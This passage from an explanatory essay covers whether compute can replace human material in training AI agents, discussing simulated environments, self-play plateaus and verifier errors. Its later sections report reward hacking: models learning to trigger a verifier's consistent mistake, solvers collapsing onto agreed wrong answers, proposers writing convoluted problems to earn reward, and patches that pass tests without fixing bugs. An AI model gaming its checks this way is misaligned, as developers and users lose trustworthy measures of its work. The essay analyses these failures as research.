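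I think the middle view fits these results best. People contributed a list of skills, a page or two of instructions and a random sample of existing documents, and everything else came from computation. At one document per environment, the main run's roughly 2,400 environments would have used only about a sixth of the collection, not counting drafts that failed the checks. But the environments were all games and simulated tools, and the benchmarks were mostly puzzles, exam questions and other simulations. A textbook page can inspire a good physics game even if the game doesn't match a real laboratory.

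### Practicing in a simulation, working in the real system

Documents can stand in for the world only if an agent that practices in a simulation also performs well outside it. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme form of simulation with a system called DreamGym, which replaces the software entirely with a language model. When the agent clicks a button, the model predicts what the page would show next and determines whether the task is complete.

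They then tested the agents in three original environments: an online shop (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld), and a set of working websites (WebArena). The table averages their results over three models and two training algorithms. An interaction is a single step, and a rollout takes about ten interactions.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 interactions in the original | 64.2 | 69.5 | 6.4 |
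| DreamGym only | 62.5 | 63.9 | 11.8 |
| DreamGym, then 5,000 in the original | 70.2 | 70.9 | 12.2 |

Training in DreamGym alone came close to training in the original environment on the shopping tasks and fell 5.6 points short on the household tasks. It did better than the original on the website tasks, where the original environment is slow and hard to reset, so ordinary reinforcement learning barely works. The paper's text gives DreamGym's success rate on the website tasks as above 30%, but no website score in its table exceeds 14.5%.

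The last row is the most useful for the middle view. Supplementing the simulation with one-sixteenth of the usual number of interactions with the original added 7 or 8 points in two of the three cases. The combination beat both the simulation alone and 80,000 interactions with the original.

DreamGym used real data even in the middle row. Chen and colleagues had trained the simulating model on recorded trajectories from the original environments, so it multiplied earlier contact with them rather than replacing it. The "real" environments are themselves research simulations. The shop, for example, has no actual customers or stock, so this tests moving from one simulation to a better one.

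Robotics allows a test in the physical world. *SimScale* (November 2026) describes a system that takes one human demonstration of a task and adapts it to many computer-generated objects. With 10 objects and 1,000 simulated trajectories per task, robots succeeded in 57.6% of real-world attempts on average. With 160 objects and 16,000 trajectories per task, they succeeded more than 96% of the time in all three tasks, without any real-world training data. Robots trained this way did as well as those that learned from a separate human demonstration for every object, and better than those that learned from programs written by GPT-6 Astra.

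This is the clearest success for multiplying human material, though it covers only three tasks. It also benefits from the fact that objects everywhere obey the same physics, which engineers have spent decades writing into simulators. Office software has no comparable set of shared rules to determine, for example, how a messaging program responds to an invalid date.

In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) wanted to simulate applications such as Slack and Instagram. They concluded that documentation alone was insufficient because it often omits constraints and error handling, so they set up test accounts on the real services. People wrote valid requests, and a model altered them to produce deliberate mistakes: a word where a number belongs, a missing field, a value out of range, or two contradictory settings. The system sent these to the live services and recorded the replies, and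 a model then wrote a simulator that reproduced them. The researchers used compute for most of the probing, but they could have learned nothing from it without access to the services.

### Results on real services

Agent World Model and Agent-World both tested their agents on real MCP servers. Agent World Model's 8-billion-parameter agent completed 11.2% of the tasks in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of live services for maps, finance and web search, up from 6.7% before training. That is about eight more tasks out of 179, and most of the gain was in finance. The 4-billion-parameter agent completed one more task than it did before training.

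Wang, Xu and colleagues also trained an agent on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 simulating the software's responses. At 8 billion parameters, this agent scored 6.1% on MCP-Universe, slightly below the untrained model. Code and a database keep reliable records of orders, which a simulating model can lose or make up. At 14 billion parameters, the agent trained on simulated responses scored 10.6%, closer to the 12.3% scored by the agent trained on the coded version.

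Dong and colleagues, a rival group, got a less favorable result when they tested Agent World Model's 8-billion-parameter agent on MCP-Mark, another benchmark built on MCP servers. The agent scored 2.4%, the same as the untrained model. Dong and colleagues' own agent scored 8.9%, and their 14-billion-parameter version scored 13.3%, up from 3.4% before training.

The larger agent improved mostly in two of the five areas. Its score rose from 9.5% to 38.1% on tasks with PostgreSQL, a standard database program, and from 3.3% to 16.6% on tasks with files. On GitHub its score stayed at 4.4%, and on Notion, a note-taking product, it rose from zero to 3.6%, which is about one task. Agent-World's environments consist of databases and files with tools for using them. Practice in these environments seems to have transferred much better to similar software than to commercial products with their own rules,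 even though the system started from real servers' specifications.

Real software also fails in ways that a clean simulation doesn't reproduce. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds 22 kinds of fault, mostly taken from developers' bug reports about popular agent software, to 199 simple tool-use tasks. In tests of 21 models, typing errors and rewordings reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Temporary failures, such as a tool that times out on the first call, reduced it by about 30%. Misleading descriptions of the tools' speed or cost reduced it by about 40%. Larger models weren't reliably more robust.

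Compute can help here once somebody has identified the problem. Zhou and colleagues rewrote about 4,000 existing training examples to include 16 of the 22 faults and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on them. This closed about 27% of the gap caused by misleading descriptions and about 27% of the gap caused by temporary failures. They had deliberately left temporary failures out of the training data, so the model had learned something more general than the faults it was trained on. The remaining gap was large, and the list of faults existed only because developers had run agents on real systems and reported what broke.

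## Does self-generated training keep improving as compute grows?

The three positions predict different results for long training runs. If compute suffices, a model that sets its own tasks should keep improving for as long as it trains. If the model needs fresh input from people or real systems, its scores should level off, and more compute shouldn't raise that level. If compute multiplies existing material, scores should also level off, but higher in runs that start with more material.

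Most self-play experiments are too short to distinguish between these. The smaller Tool-R0 models did stop improving after about three rounds, and SPADE without its documents peaked just over a quarter of the way through training. But a badly designed training method can also cause a plateau, so a plateau is evidence against the compute view only if better methods can't remove it.

### Why self-play stalls

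One cause of plateaus in self-play is how the proposer is rewarded. Most systems reward it for tasks that the solver sometimes fails, and it can easily produce such tasks by making simple ones confusing. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier systems plateaued because, over a long run, the proposer learned to write artificially complicated problems that earned the reward but didn't help the solver with anything else.

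The solver's answers can also become less varied. Researchers measure variety with entropy, the average of −log₂ p over the tokens a model writes, where p is the probability the model gave each token. Entropy is one bit when the model chooses evenly between two tokens, and zero when it gives one token all the probability. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more probable, so entropy tends to fall. When it is near zero, eight attempts at a task are nearly identical, so they all pass or all fail. The solver then learns nothing from them, and a proposer rewarded for intermediate pass rates gets no reward.

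The remaining cause is the hardest to fix. A model learns from its successes, so if it never produces a solution, it has nothing to learn from.

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) looked for these problems in the Absolute Zero Reasoner's code models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Entropy fell during training at both sizes. It fell more slowly when they froze the proposer, and the proposer's entropy stayed above the solver's. The proposer did keep making its tasks harder, which they checked by having models attempt 800 deduction tasks sampled from different stages of training. Changing the proposer's reward to favor a 50% solve rate lowered validation accuracy by 2%.

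The most important measurement compares the trained model with the original when both get many tries. The trained model solved more problems in a few tries, but the original did slightly better with many. That difference wasn't statistically significant. Still, if self-play had taught the model to solve new kinds of problem, we would expect it to stay ahead however many tries both models got. The result suggests that training mostly reduced the number of tries the model needed to find answers it could already reach.

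Chae and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that self-play can't give any probability to a solution that has none in the base model. This applies only when the probability is exactly zero, and a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any sequence of words. In practice, the limit is how many attempts a developer has the compute to run. Training on easier tasks can also make a rare solution more common, until the model finds it often enough to learn from it.

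Other experiments suggest that the limit exists but can move. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 existing mathematics problems. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, the share of problems the model could solve within 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%. On most mathematics benchmarks that share fell, even though the model did better on its first try. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, applied self-play to one hard programming problem at a time, using only a Python interpreter. Success rates rose by 35 percentage points, except on problems where the original model almost never produced a correct answer.

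### A solver, a conjecturer and a guide

Bailey and colleagues tried to remove the known causes of plateaus and then ran self-play for much longer than earlier groups had. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, works on 3,323 mathematics problems written in Lean. It starts from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to write Lean proofs. Copies of this model fill three roles. The solver writes proofs, the conjecturer (the paper's name for the proposer) writes practice problems, and the guide scores those problems for relevance and clarity.

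In each round, the solver attempts each of the 3,323 problems eight times. For each problem the solver has never solved, the conjecturer writes a related theorem that should be easier, and the solver attempts that eight times too. Lean verifies the proofs. The solver then trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems it solved in at most half of its attempts.

The conjecturer's reward is a product:

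reward = difficulty score × guide score

The difficulty score is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate on the practice problem. The score is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The guide rates the practice problem's relevance to the unsolved problem from 0 to 5, then adds as many as 2 points for a simple conclusion and 1 point if no premise is redundant. If it rates the conclusion as highly complex, the guide score is zero.

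One target theorem, for example, required a proof that considered different orderings of some side lengths. Late in training, the conjecturer wrote a version that assumed one ordering. Suppose the solver proved this version in two of eight attempts, and the guide gave it 4 for relevance and full marks for clarity. The reward would be 0.75 × 7, or 5.25, before the system rescales it. A tangled problem that the solver proved only once would have a higher difficulty score, 0.875, but its guide score of zero would make its reward zero. Multiplying the scores therefore keeps a useless task from getting a large reward for difficulty, provided the guide gives it a low score. SPADE adds its two terms, so such a task can still get a large reward.

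The main run lasted more than 200 rounds and generated over 6 billion tokens. Bailey and colleagues also ran versions with parts removed:

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| No guide | Conjecturer wrote tangled problems; solver solved fewer targets |
| Conjecturer not trained | Solver soon mastered the practice problems; result worse than with no guide |
| No guide, and conjecturer not shown the targets | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
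| Solver trained with CISPO, a common group-based method | Solver's entropy collapsed; self-play added essentially nothing |

Without the guide, over 80% of the practice problems had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems. Their conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the original length. The solver could prove more of these problems, so it had more data to train on, but it made less progress on the targets. Someone counting valid tasks of intermediate difficulty would have thought the data was improving.

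With CISPO, the solver's success rates clustered at 0% and 100% as its answers became uniform. The conjecturer gets no reward at either extreme, so it stopped learning as well.

These comparisons help the case for compute. Two causes of plateaus were at least partly faults in the training method, and correcting them improved the result on the same 3,323 problems.

### Where the curve levels off

To estimate each method's limit, Bailey and colleagues fitted Khatri and colleagues' formula for an S-shaped curve to the share of the 3,323 problems that the solver had solved at least once so far. They measured compute in generations, or outputs from the model. The curve approaches but never reaches a ceiling, called its asymptote. With a steepness of 1, a run needs nine times as much compute to make 90% of its total gain as to make half of it, and 99 times as much to make 99%, so solving the last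 few problems takes a lot of compute.

The fitted asymptote was 67.1% for the full system and 65.5% without the guide. The full system's asymptote was 7% above the best reinforcement learning method the group tested without practice problems. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data gave asymptotes with a standard deviation of 1.1%, and leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered the asymptote by 1.6%. The guide's effect on the asymptote is therefore only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the fit, although the guided run was ahead throughout training.

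The gain on hard problems is easier to interpret. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 problems unsolved after 4 million generations. Self-Guided Self-Play solved almost 10% of these, about 130, in 8 million generations. Some of that gain comes from the longer run, and some comes from selecting problems that the ordinary run had missed, since a second ordinary run would probably solve a few of them.

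After 6.3 million generations, the 7-billion-parameter model had also solved more of the problems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solves with four tries per problem. But by then the small model's run had used about 1,900 generations per target problem, and it had trained on those problems throughout. The comparison shows that training compute can make up for model size on a known set of problems, but not that the small model would do better on new ones.

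An asymptote of 67% is weaker evidence against the compute view than it looks, because the formula assumes that there is a ceiling. To test how much this assumption matters, Cheng and colleagues fitted two reinforcement learning runs with both the S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. The group then continued the runs to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included coding problems flattened. A fitted asymptote is therefore a weak basis for predicting what a run ten times longer would do.

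Some of the unsolved third may also be impossible to prove. A model translated these problems into Lean, and mistranslation can make a true statement false. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to remove problems it judged unprovable, but it probably missed some.

### What people supplied, and whether a model could supply it

The target problems came mostly from NuminaMath, a collection that ranges from school exercises to undergraduate mathematics. The conjecturer depended on these problems to stay useful, since self-play without them did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. People also wrote Lean, and the base model had learned from human mathematics before the run.

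Bailey and colleagues also tuned the guide's instructions by hand. Before the main experiments, they did a long test run, read the generated problems to find flaws, and changed the instructions to mark down problems with those flaws, then repeated the process. They say the details of these instructions greatly affect the generated problems. The solver also kept getting stuck in infinite loops with one of Lean's commands, so they stopped rewarding proofs that used it.

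A current model could probably do much of this revising. If four-fifths of the problems have tangled conclusions, a model given a hundred of them should detect the pattern. Models already did similar work in this project. GPT-5 mini filtered the targets, and GPT-4.1 mini wrote the 2,048 examples used to train the guide on its output format. Detecting a flaw that nobody has described would be harder, especially if the problems look elegant but teach nothing.

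Even that may not require human taste, because the run records which practice problems came before each breakthrough, and the guide could learn from this which problems are useful. Bailey and colleagues propose training the guide this way, and think a frozen guide is probably not enough for the hardest problems.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, tried a version of the idea on tasks that include some with no single right answer. They train the judging model alongside the proposer and solver, on pairs of answers ranked without using the judge's own scores. For instance, they assume that an answer assembled from solved subtasks is better than one written in a single pass. Performance kept improving for at least ten rounds, whereas the systems they compared it with got worse after two. Overall performance was weaker with a frozen judge. However, the system refines a human standard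 rather than inventing one, because the judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, which already scored answers according to human preferences, and people chose the rules for ranking the pairs.

### Other long runs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, offer a way to detect when a self-play loop has run out of new material. After each round, they train a small separate model on the text of that round's questions and answers. They then measure how badly this model predicts the next round's text:

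gain = average prediction loss on the new round − average prediction loss on the old round

The learnable information gain is about zero if the new round resembles the old one, because the small model predicts both equally well.

The group ran a loop based on R-Zero for 15 rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model. The gain reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked in round 4. The table shows results on 500 held-out mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each.

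| Round | Average success per attempt | Solved in at least one of 8 | Distinct correct methods per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

By the end, more compute was making the model worse. All six methods that the group tested, including Absolute Zero, showed the same rise, plateau and decline, and each time the gain fell to a low level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. When they stopped a loop at this point and added selected problems from public mathematics collections, the average score rose by another 2.1 points. They used only the questions from these collections and had the model generate the answers, so the improvement came from new tasks rather than new solutions.

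Wang and colleagues explain the decline with the data processing inequality. As the chess example showed, that argument leaves out what a model can still derive from information it already has. It also doesn't fully fit their experiment. They write in an appendix that the 15-round loop matched answers against ground truth. If it did, an outside source of correct answers didn't prevent the decline.

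The gain also measures novelty rather than usefulness. Random text would score well because it is hard to predict, and the tangled theorems from the unguided conjecturer might have too, at least when they first appeared. A positive gain is therefore weak evidence that a run is producing useful data, though a gain near zero is still a good reason to stop one.

Results from other domains are mixed. *SQL-Zero* (2026) describes a model that trains itself to write database queries. After the first round of self-play, two more rounds raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score only from 57.4% to 58.4%, while the 3-billion-parameter version's score rose from 43.7% to 45.3% and then fell to 44.0%. The tasks became less varied over time. A study covered in the survey by Chen and colleagues describes collapse as the default outcome when a training loop loses either its filter on new tasks or a reward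 tied to something real.

The best evidence for the compute view comes from an experiment that started with no human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) begins with two small models with random weights. One model, the generator, writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and the other, the learner, is trained to predict the bytes that the programs print. The generator gets a higher reward when training on a program's output would push the learner further in the direction it has recently been moving. This discourages both programs whose output the learner already predicts well and programs that print noise.

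The group then tested the learner on real text, images and audio, none of which it had trained on. Its prediction loss followed a power law in compute:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−b)

For web text, b was 0.123, so ten times as much compute cuts the loss above the floor, E, by about 25%. Randomly chosen programs in the same language gave much slower progress. New learners also did better when they trained on programs from later in the generator's training, so the data was improving. Compute therefore raised the quality of the training data with almost no human material, and the results show no sign of an early plateau.

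This is still a long way from agentic work. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers used real text and DNA to choose the training settings and tried several rewards before settling on this one. The floor also matters, because an agent needs both general patterns, such as repetition and nesting, and facts about a particular world. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish the two and say that a model can get the facts only by interacting with that world. Self-play may be able to teach an agent to keep track of nested steps, but not a particular company's refund policy.

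The loops that lasted longest on reasoning tasks kept some outside reference, although not every long run fits the pattern of closed loops failing and open ones succeeding. Self-Guided Self-Play returned to the same human problems every round, and J-Zero started with a judge that already reflected human preferences. Both used outside material that was fixed at the start, which fits the middle view better than the claim that people must keep contributing.

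### An experiment that would decide it

A run that keeps improving can be hard to interpret, because later rounds usually have more data as well as a better model proposing the tasks. Schröder (2026) tried to separate these effects in *The Frontier Must Grow*. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote Lua programs, predicted what they would print, and trained on the interpreter's answers for the programs it got wrong. Over three rounds, as the pool grew from 300 programs to 2,100, its score on a new exam rose from 8.3% to 16.7%. But when the original model proposed all 2,100 programs at once, training on them raised the score to 14.6%. About three-quarters of the gain came without improving the proposer, and the remaining difference was too small to be conclusive. The same approach brought no gain on tasks in code repositories.

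A decisive test would need that control and a much longer run. Researchers could train a software agent by self-play until its success rate levels off on hard tasks that they collected separately and kept out of training. They would then copy the agent and continue in four ways, giving each copy ten times the compute used so far:

- One copy carries on unchanged.
- Another may rewrite its own prompts, guide and task types, with nobody reading its output.
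- Another gets a larger stock of existing code and documents.
- The last gets a few thousand new tasks from experts, along with access to software it hasn't used before.

They would repeat this with several random seeds and at least two model sizes, since a larger model might level off later. A large company should be able to afford this. A run ten times as long as Self-Guided Self-Play's would take about 80 million generations, and Reflection made over 100 million attempts, many of them long software tasks, to train one model.

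If the copy that rewrites its own instructions starts improving again and keeps pace with the copy that gets expert tasks, compute is enough for this kind of work. If only the expert tasks and new software restart progress, training needs people and real systems in addition to compute. If the larger stock of existing code and documents works about as well as the new expert tasks, the amount of material was limiting progress, and developers can add more from what people have already written.

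## Can the checking of answers be automated?

Self-play, search distillation and generated environments all train a model on attempts that a verifier has accepted. When the verifier accepts only one attempt in a group, GRPO pushes the model hard toward it, even if that attempt is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that the algorithm amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. Compute is therefore enough only if it can supply good verifiers as well as tasks and attempts.

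### How much judgment a verifier contains

Checking answers with Lean or the Python interpreter involves the least judgment, because both apply fixed rules, but somebody still has to decide what to ask. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 findings across five collections of Lean problems, including statements that were vacuously true and statements that nobody could prove.

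Writing unit tests takes more judgment, because someone has to choose which inputs to try and what the code should return for each. In another audit from the survey, an automated attacker searched for incorrect patches that would still pass the tests, and found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried.

Comparing a simulated application's database before and after an attempt also takes judgment, because whoever writes the verifier has to decide which changes matter. If a customer wants to return one of the three items in an order, a verifier that checks only for the new return record would accept an agent that also canceled the other two. A verifier that requires an exact match with a reference database might reject an agent that added a harmless note to the order. In one study of scripted verifiers for tool use, 13 leading models exploited flaws at rates between 0% and 22.3%.

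Both the expert who writes a rubric and the model that applies it can make mistakes. One weak judging model had a false-acceptance rate of 10.3% on medical criteria and 19.8% on scientific ones, measured against a panel of stronger models.

A developer could also check answers against what later happens. In the due-diligence example, the developer would wait to see whether the dental equipment company's legal costs return next year. But this takes a year, and a careless memo can turn out right by luck, so the developer would need results from many deals. The developer would still have to decide what counts as success and over what period.

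### How half the accepted examples can be wrong

Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at hard tasks and gets 1% of them right. The verifier accepts every correct attempt and 1% of the wrong ones. That gives 100 correct training examples and 99 wrong ones, so about half are wrong even though the verifier judges 99% of attempts correctly.

In general, if p is the share of attempts that are correct, t the chance that the verifier accepts a correct attempt, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one, then

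share of accepted attempts that are correct = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

The table keeps the same verifier and changes only how often the model succeeds.

| Attempts that are correct | Correct attempts accepted, per 10,000 | Wrong attempts accepted, per 10,000 | Share of accepted attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 100 | 99% |

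A verifier that works well on easy tasks can be nearly useless on hard ones, where extra search is supposed to help.

More attempts at the same task don't improve the ratio. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a correct answer after N attempts, if the developer picks one of the accepted attempts at random:

S(N) = (tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = tp + f(1 − p)

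With the numbers above, the chance is about 44% after 100 attempts, and it never rises above 50.3%.

More search can make the data worse across a collection of tasks. Suppose a model solves 50 tasks half the time and another 50 never. The verifier again accepts 1% of wrong attempts, and the developer keeps the first accepted attempt at each task. With one attempt per task, about 3% of the accepted solutions are wrong. With up to 10 attempts, about 10% are wrong, and with up to 100, about 39%. After the first few, extra attempts add almost nothing on the solvable tasks, but each one on an impossible task is another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong solution.

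Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern with real test suites for short Python problems. When they assumed that a wrong solution does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. They used 2024 models and measured the answers, not the effect of training on those answers. They expect the same errors to limit training data developers collect this way.

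The usual screen for difficulty doesn't fully solve the problem. Some buyers of environments ask for at least one success in 64 rollouts. An impossible task whose checker wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts would pass this screen 47% of the time.

A developer could instead spend more compute on verifying, but adding judging models helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent, because they tend to make the same ones. If two verifiers each wrongly accepted 1% of bad attempts, and their mistakes were independent, only one bad attempt in 10,000 would get past both. The share of wrong examples would drop from half to about 1%. Iyengar found, however, that a third of the wrong answers to a standard set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judging models. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result, in which nine leading judging models were worth about two independent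 votes. A second kind of evidence, such as running the code, is therefore likely to help more than another judging model.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

A dataset that is half wrong may still be useful. If the 99 wrong attempts are wrong in 99 different ways, they push the model in different directions, while the 100 correct ones have more in common. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes this case with

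J = share of correct attempts accepted − share of wrong attempts accepted

As long as J is above zero, random errors mainly slow the model's learning rather than change what it eventually learns. In the example above, J is 0.99.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested how much random scoring error training can tolerate. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on basic Python problems with some of the scores reversed. When they reversed all the scores in 20% of the groups of attempts, the model's final result stayed within 1 percentage point of what it achieved with correct scores, though given the uncertainty, the loss could be nearly 3 points. Reversing the scores of 10% of individual attempts lowered the result by about 4 points.

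They then replaced the tests with a judging model that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. The trained model's best score was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. These were single runs, and the two judges differed in how often they erred and in the kinds of errors they made.

The kind of error matters because a model can learn to trigger a mistake that the verifier makes consistently. In a controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing one particular word. The model learned to include the word, and its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound verifier. When the verifier made this mistake only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. The survey concludes that the harm depends less on how often a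 verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error.

This is reward hacking, which the people Barber and Denain interviewed worried about most. It limits what compute can achieve because a longer run gives the model more chances to find a flaw in the checking. Once the model finds one, most of the additional accepted trajectories exploit it.

Hacked trajectories can also damage later models. In one experiment, researchers trained six models to imitate trajectories, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six began hacking within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Filtering the trajectories with a correct verifier could prevent this, but a developer who had one would have used it from the start.

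Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and short programs. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifier errors in long agentic tasks.

### A filter that runs every program twice

Verifiers matter for choosing tasks as well as for scoring attempts. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two uses in a self-play system similar to the Absolute Zero Reasoner. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs as the proposer and predicted their output as the solver.

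The experiments varied three parts of the system: the solver's score, the proposer's reward and the filter on programs. The solver's score came either from matching the interpreter's output or from agreement among 16 answers, with each answer earning the share of the 16 that matched it. The proposer earned more for tasks that the solver got wrong. Depending on the run, a wrong answer was one that differed from the interpreter's output or from the output the proposer had claimed. The filter, which was like the Absolute Zero Reasoner's, could be on or off. When on, it admitted only programs that ran without an error and gave the same output twice.

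They repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operations, in which every valid expression gives exactly one whole number. The table shows accuracy on held-out problems after training.

| Proposer's reference | Solver scored by | Filter | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Interpreter | Interpreter | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
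| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Interpreter | Interpreter | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | Interpreter | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the Python task, every run with the filter learned and every run without it collapsed, whatever the rewards.

The runs scored by agreement collapsed because the solver can get the maximum score without being right. If it starts answering "0" to everything, all 16 answers match and get the maximum score, and because identical scores give no learning signal, training doesn't correct it. Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the agreement score and real accuracy. Without the filter, the gap reached almost 1 within about 200 steps, meaning the solver got nearly the maximum score with almost no correct answers. The collapse came sooner when the proposer's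 reward used the interpreter's output. Pu and colleagues attribute this to that proposer writing cleaner programs, on which the solver could more easily settle into agreement.

The solvers scored by the interpreter failed for another reason. Without the filter, the proposer filled the pool with programs whose output can change from one run to the next, for example because it depends on the order in which Python lists the members of a set. Such a task has no single right answer to learn. The toy language doesn't allow programs like that, so the solvers scored by the interpreter stayed close to their starting accuracy there. The solvers scored by agreement got worse in both languages. The toy results come from only 150 test problems, so the gains of 7 to 10 points with the filter could partly be chance, but a fall from 0.53 to 0.18 is too large to be explained that way.

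Even an imperfect filter did damage. In the version with the least access to the truth, Pu and colleagues let in some of the programs that failed the filter. Letting in 5% of them raised the gap between agreement and accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44, although accuracy on held-out problems barely changed. Accuracy was still 0.65 at 20% but fell to 0.004 at 40%, so a developer who watched only the held-out score would have had little warning.

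The filter's simplicity gives some support to the view that compute suffices. The filter was indispensable on the Python task, but somebody wrote it once, it requires only one extra run of each program, and nobody has to look at the tasks. By contrast, the guide in Self-Guided Self-Play needed much more careful instructions.

However, the runs lasted at most 700 steps. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence always collapsed, by roughly step 1,000 even in the most stable settings, so the filter may have only delayed the collapse of the agreement-based runs. Learning also stalled. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposed tasks entered the pool, mostly because their difficulty was no longer suitable. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

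The rule also works only for tasks with one definite answer that a program can compute. Two good analysts could defend different earnings figures in the due-diligence memo, so a filter that required identical answers would reject a good task.

### What audits of real coding tasks found

SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it is to get verifiers right even with expert help. To create it in 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500, which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers on each task.

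They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests passed only fixes written in a particular way. In one case, the tests imported a new function by a name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. The flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks and solutions. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

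The tests also accept some bad patches. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organization METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who wrote each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had originally merged. Some rejected patches were just badly written, while others broke other code or didn't fix the bug.

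METR notes that the agents couldn't respond to comments, as a human developer would, and that better prompting might fix many of the problems. The newest model in its sample was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. Reviewers also looked at a few patches that had failed the tests, and found a good one in only 1 of 27 tasks. OpenAI's rate was far higher, probably because it chose tasks that models tended to fail, and flawed tests are one cause of failure.

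Both findings matter for training because developers build many training tasks in the same way. The maintainer of the date library wrote a test to confirm one particular fix. When developers use that test as a verifier, it has to accept every valid fix and reject all others, which the maintainer never intended it to do.

OpenAI had recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement. It later audited that benchmark too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This time AI did much of the auditing. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process labeled 200 tasks as broken. Engineers, five per task, reviewed the same 286 tasks and labeled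 249 as broken.

The agents were therefore useful but missed some of what the engineers saw. The two groups differed most on tests that cover too little, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Such tests let incomplete fixes pass, so they are also the easiest for a model in training to exploit. Because the engineers reviewed only the tasks the filter had flagged, the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed.

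### Tests and rubrics written by models

If existing tests are weak, a model can write more. By some measures, some models already write better tests than people do. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) uses the mutation score, which is the percentage of small bugs, inserted into working code by a program, that the tests detect. Claude's tests detected 75% of the bugs, Cursor's 65%, and Codex's 55%, compared with 57% for tests written by people.

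A mutation score measures how well tests detect changes to the code, not whether the code was correct to begin with. If the date function already returns the wrong day, a test that expects that day can still score well, so a verifier also needs information about what the code should do.

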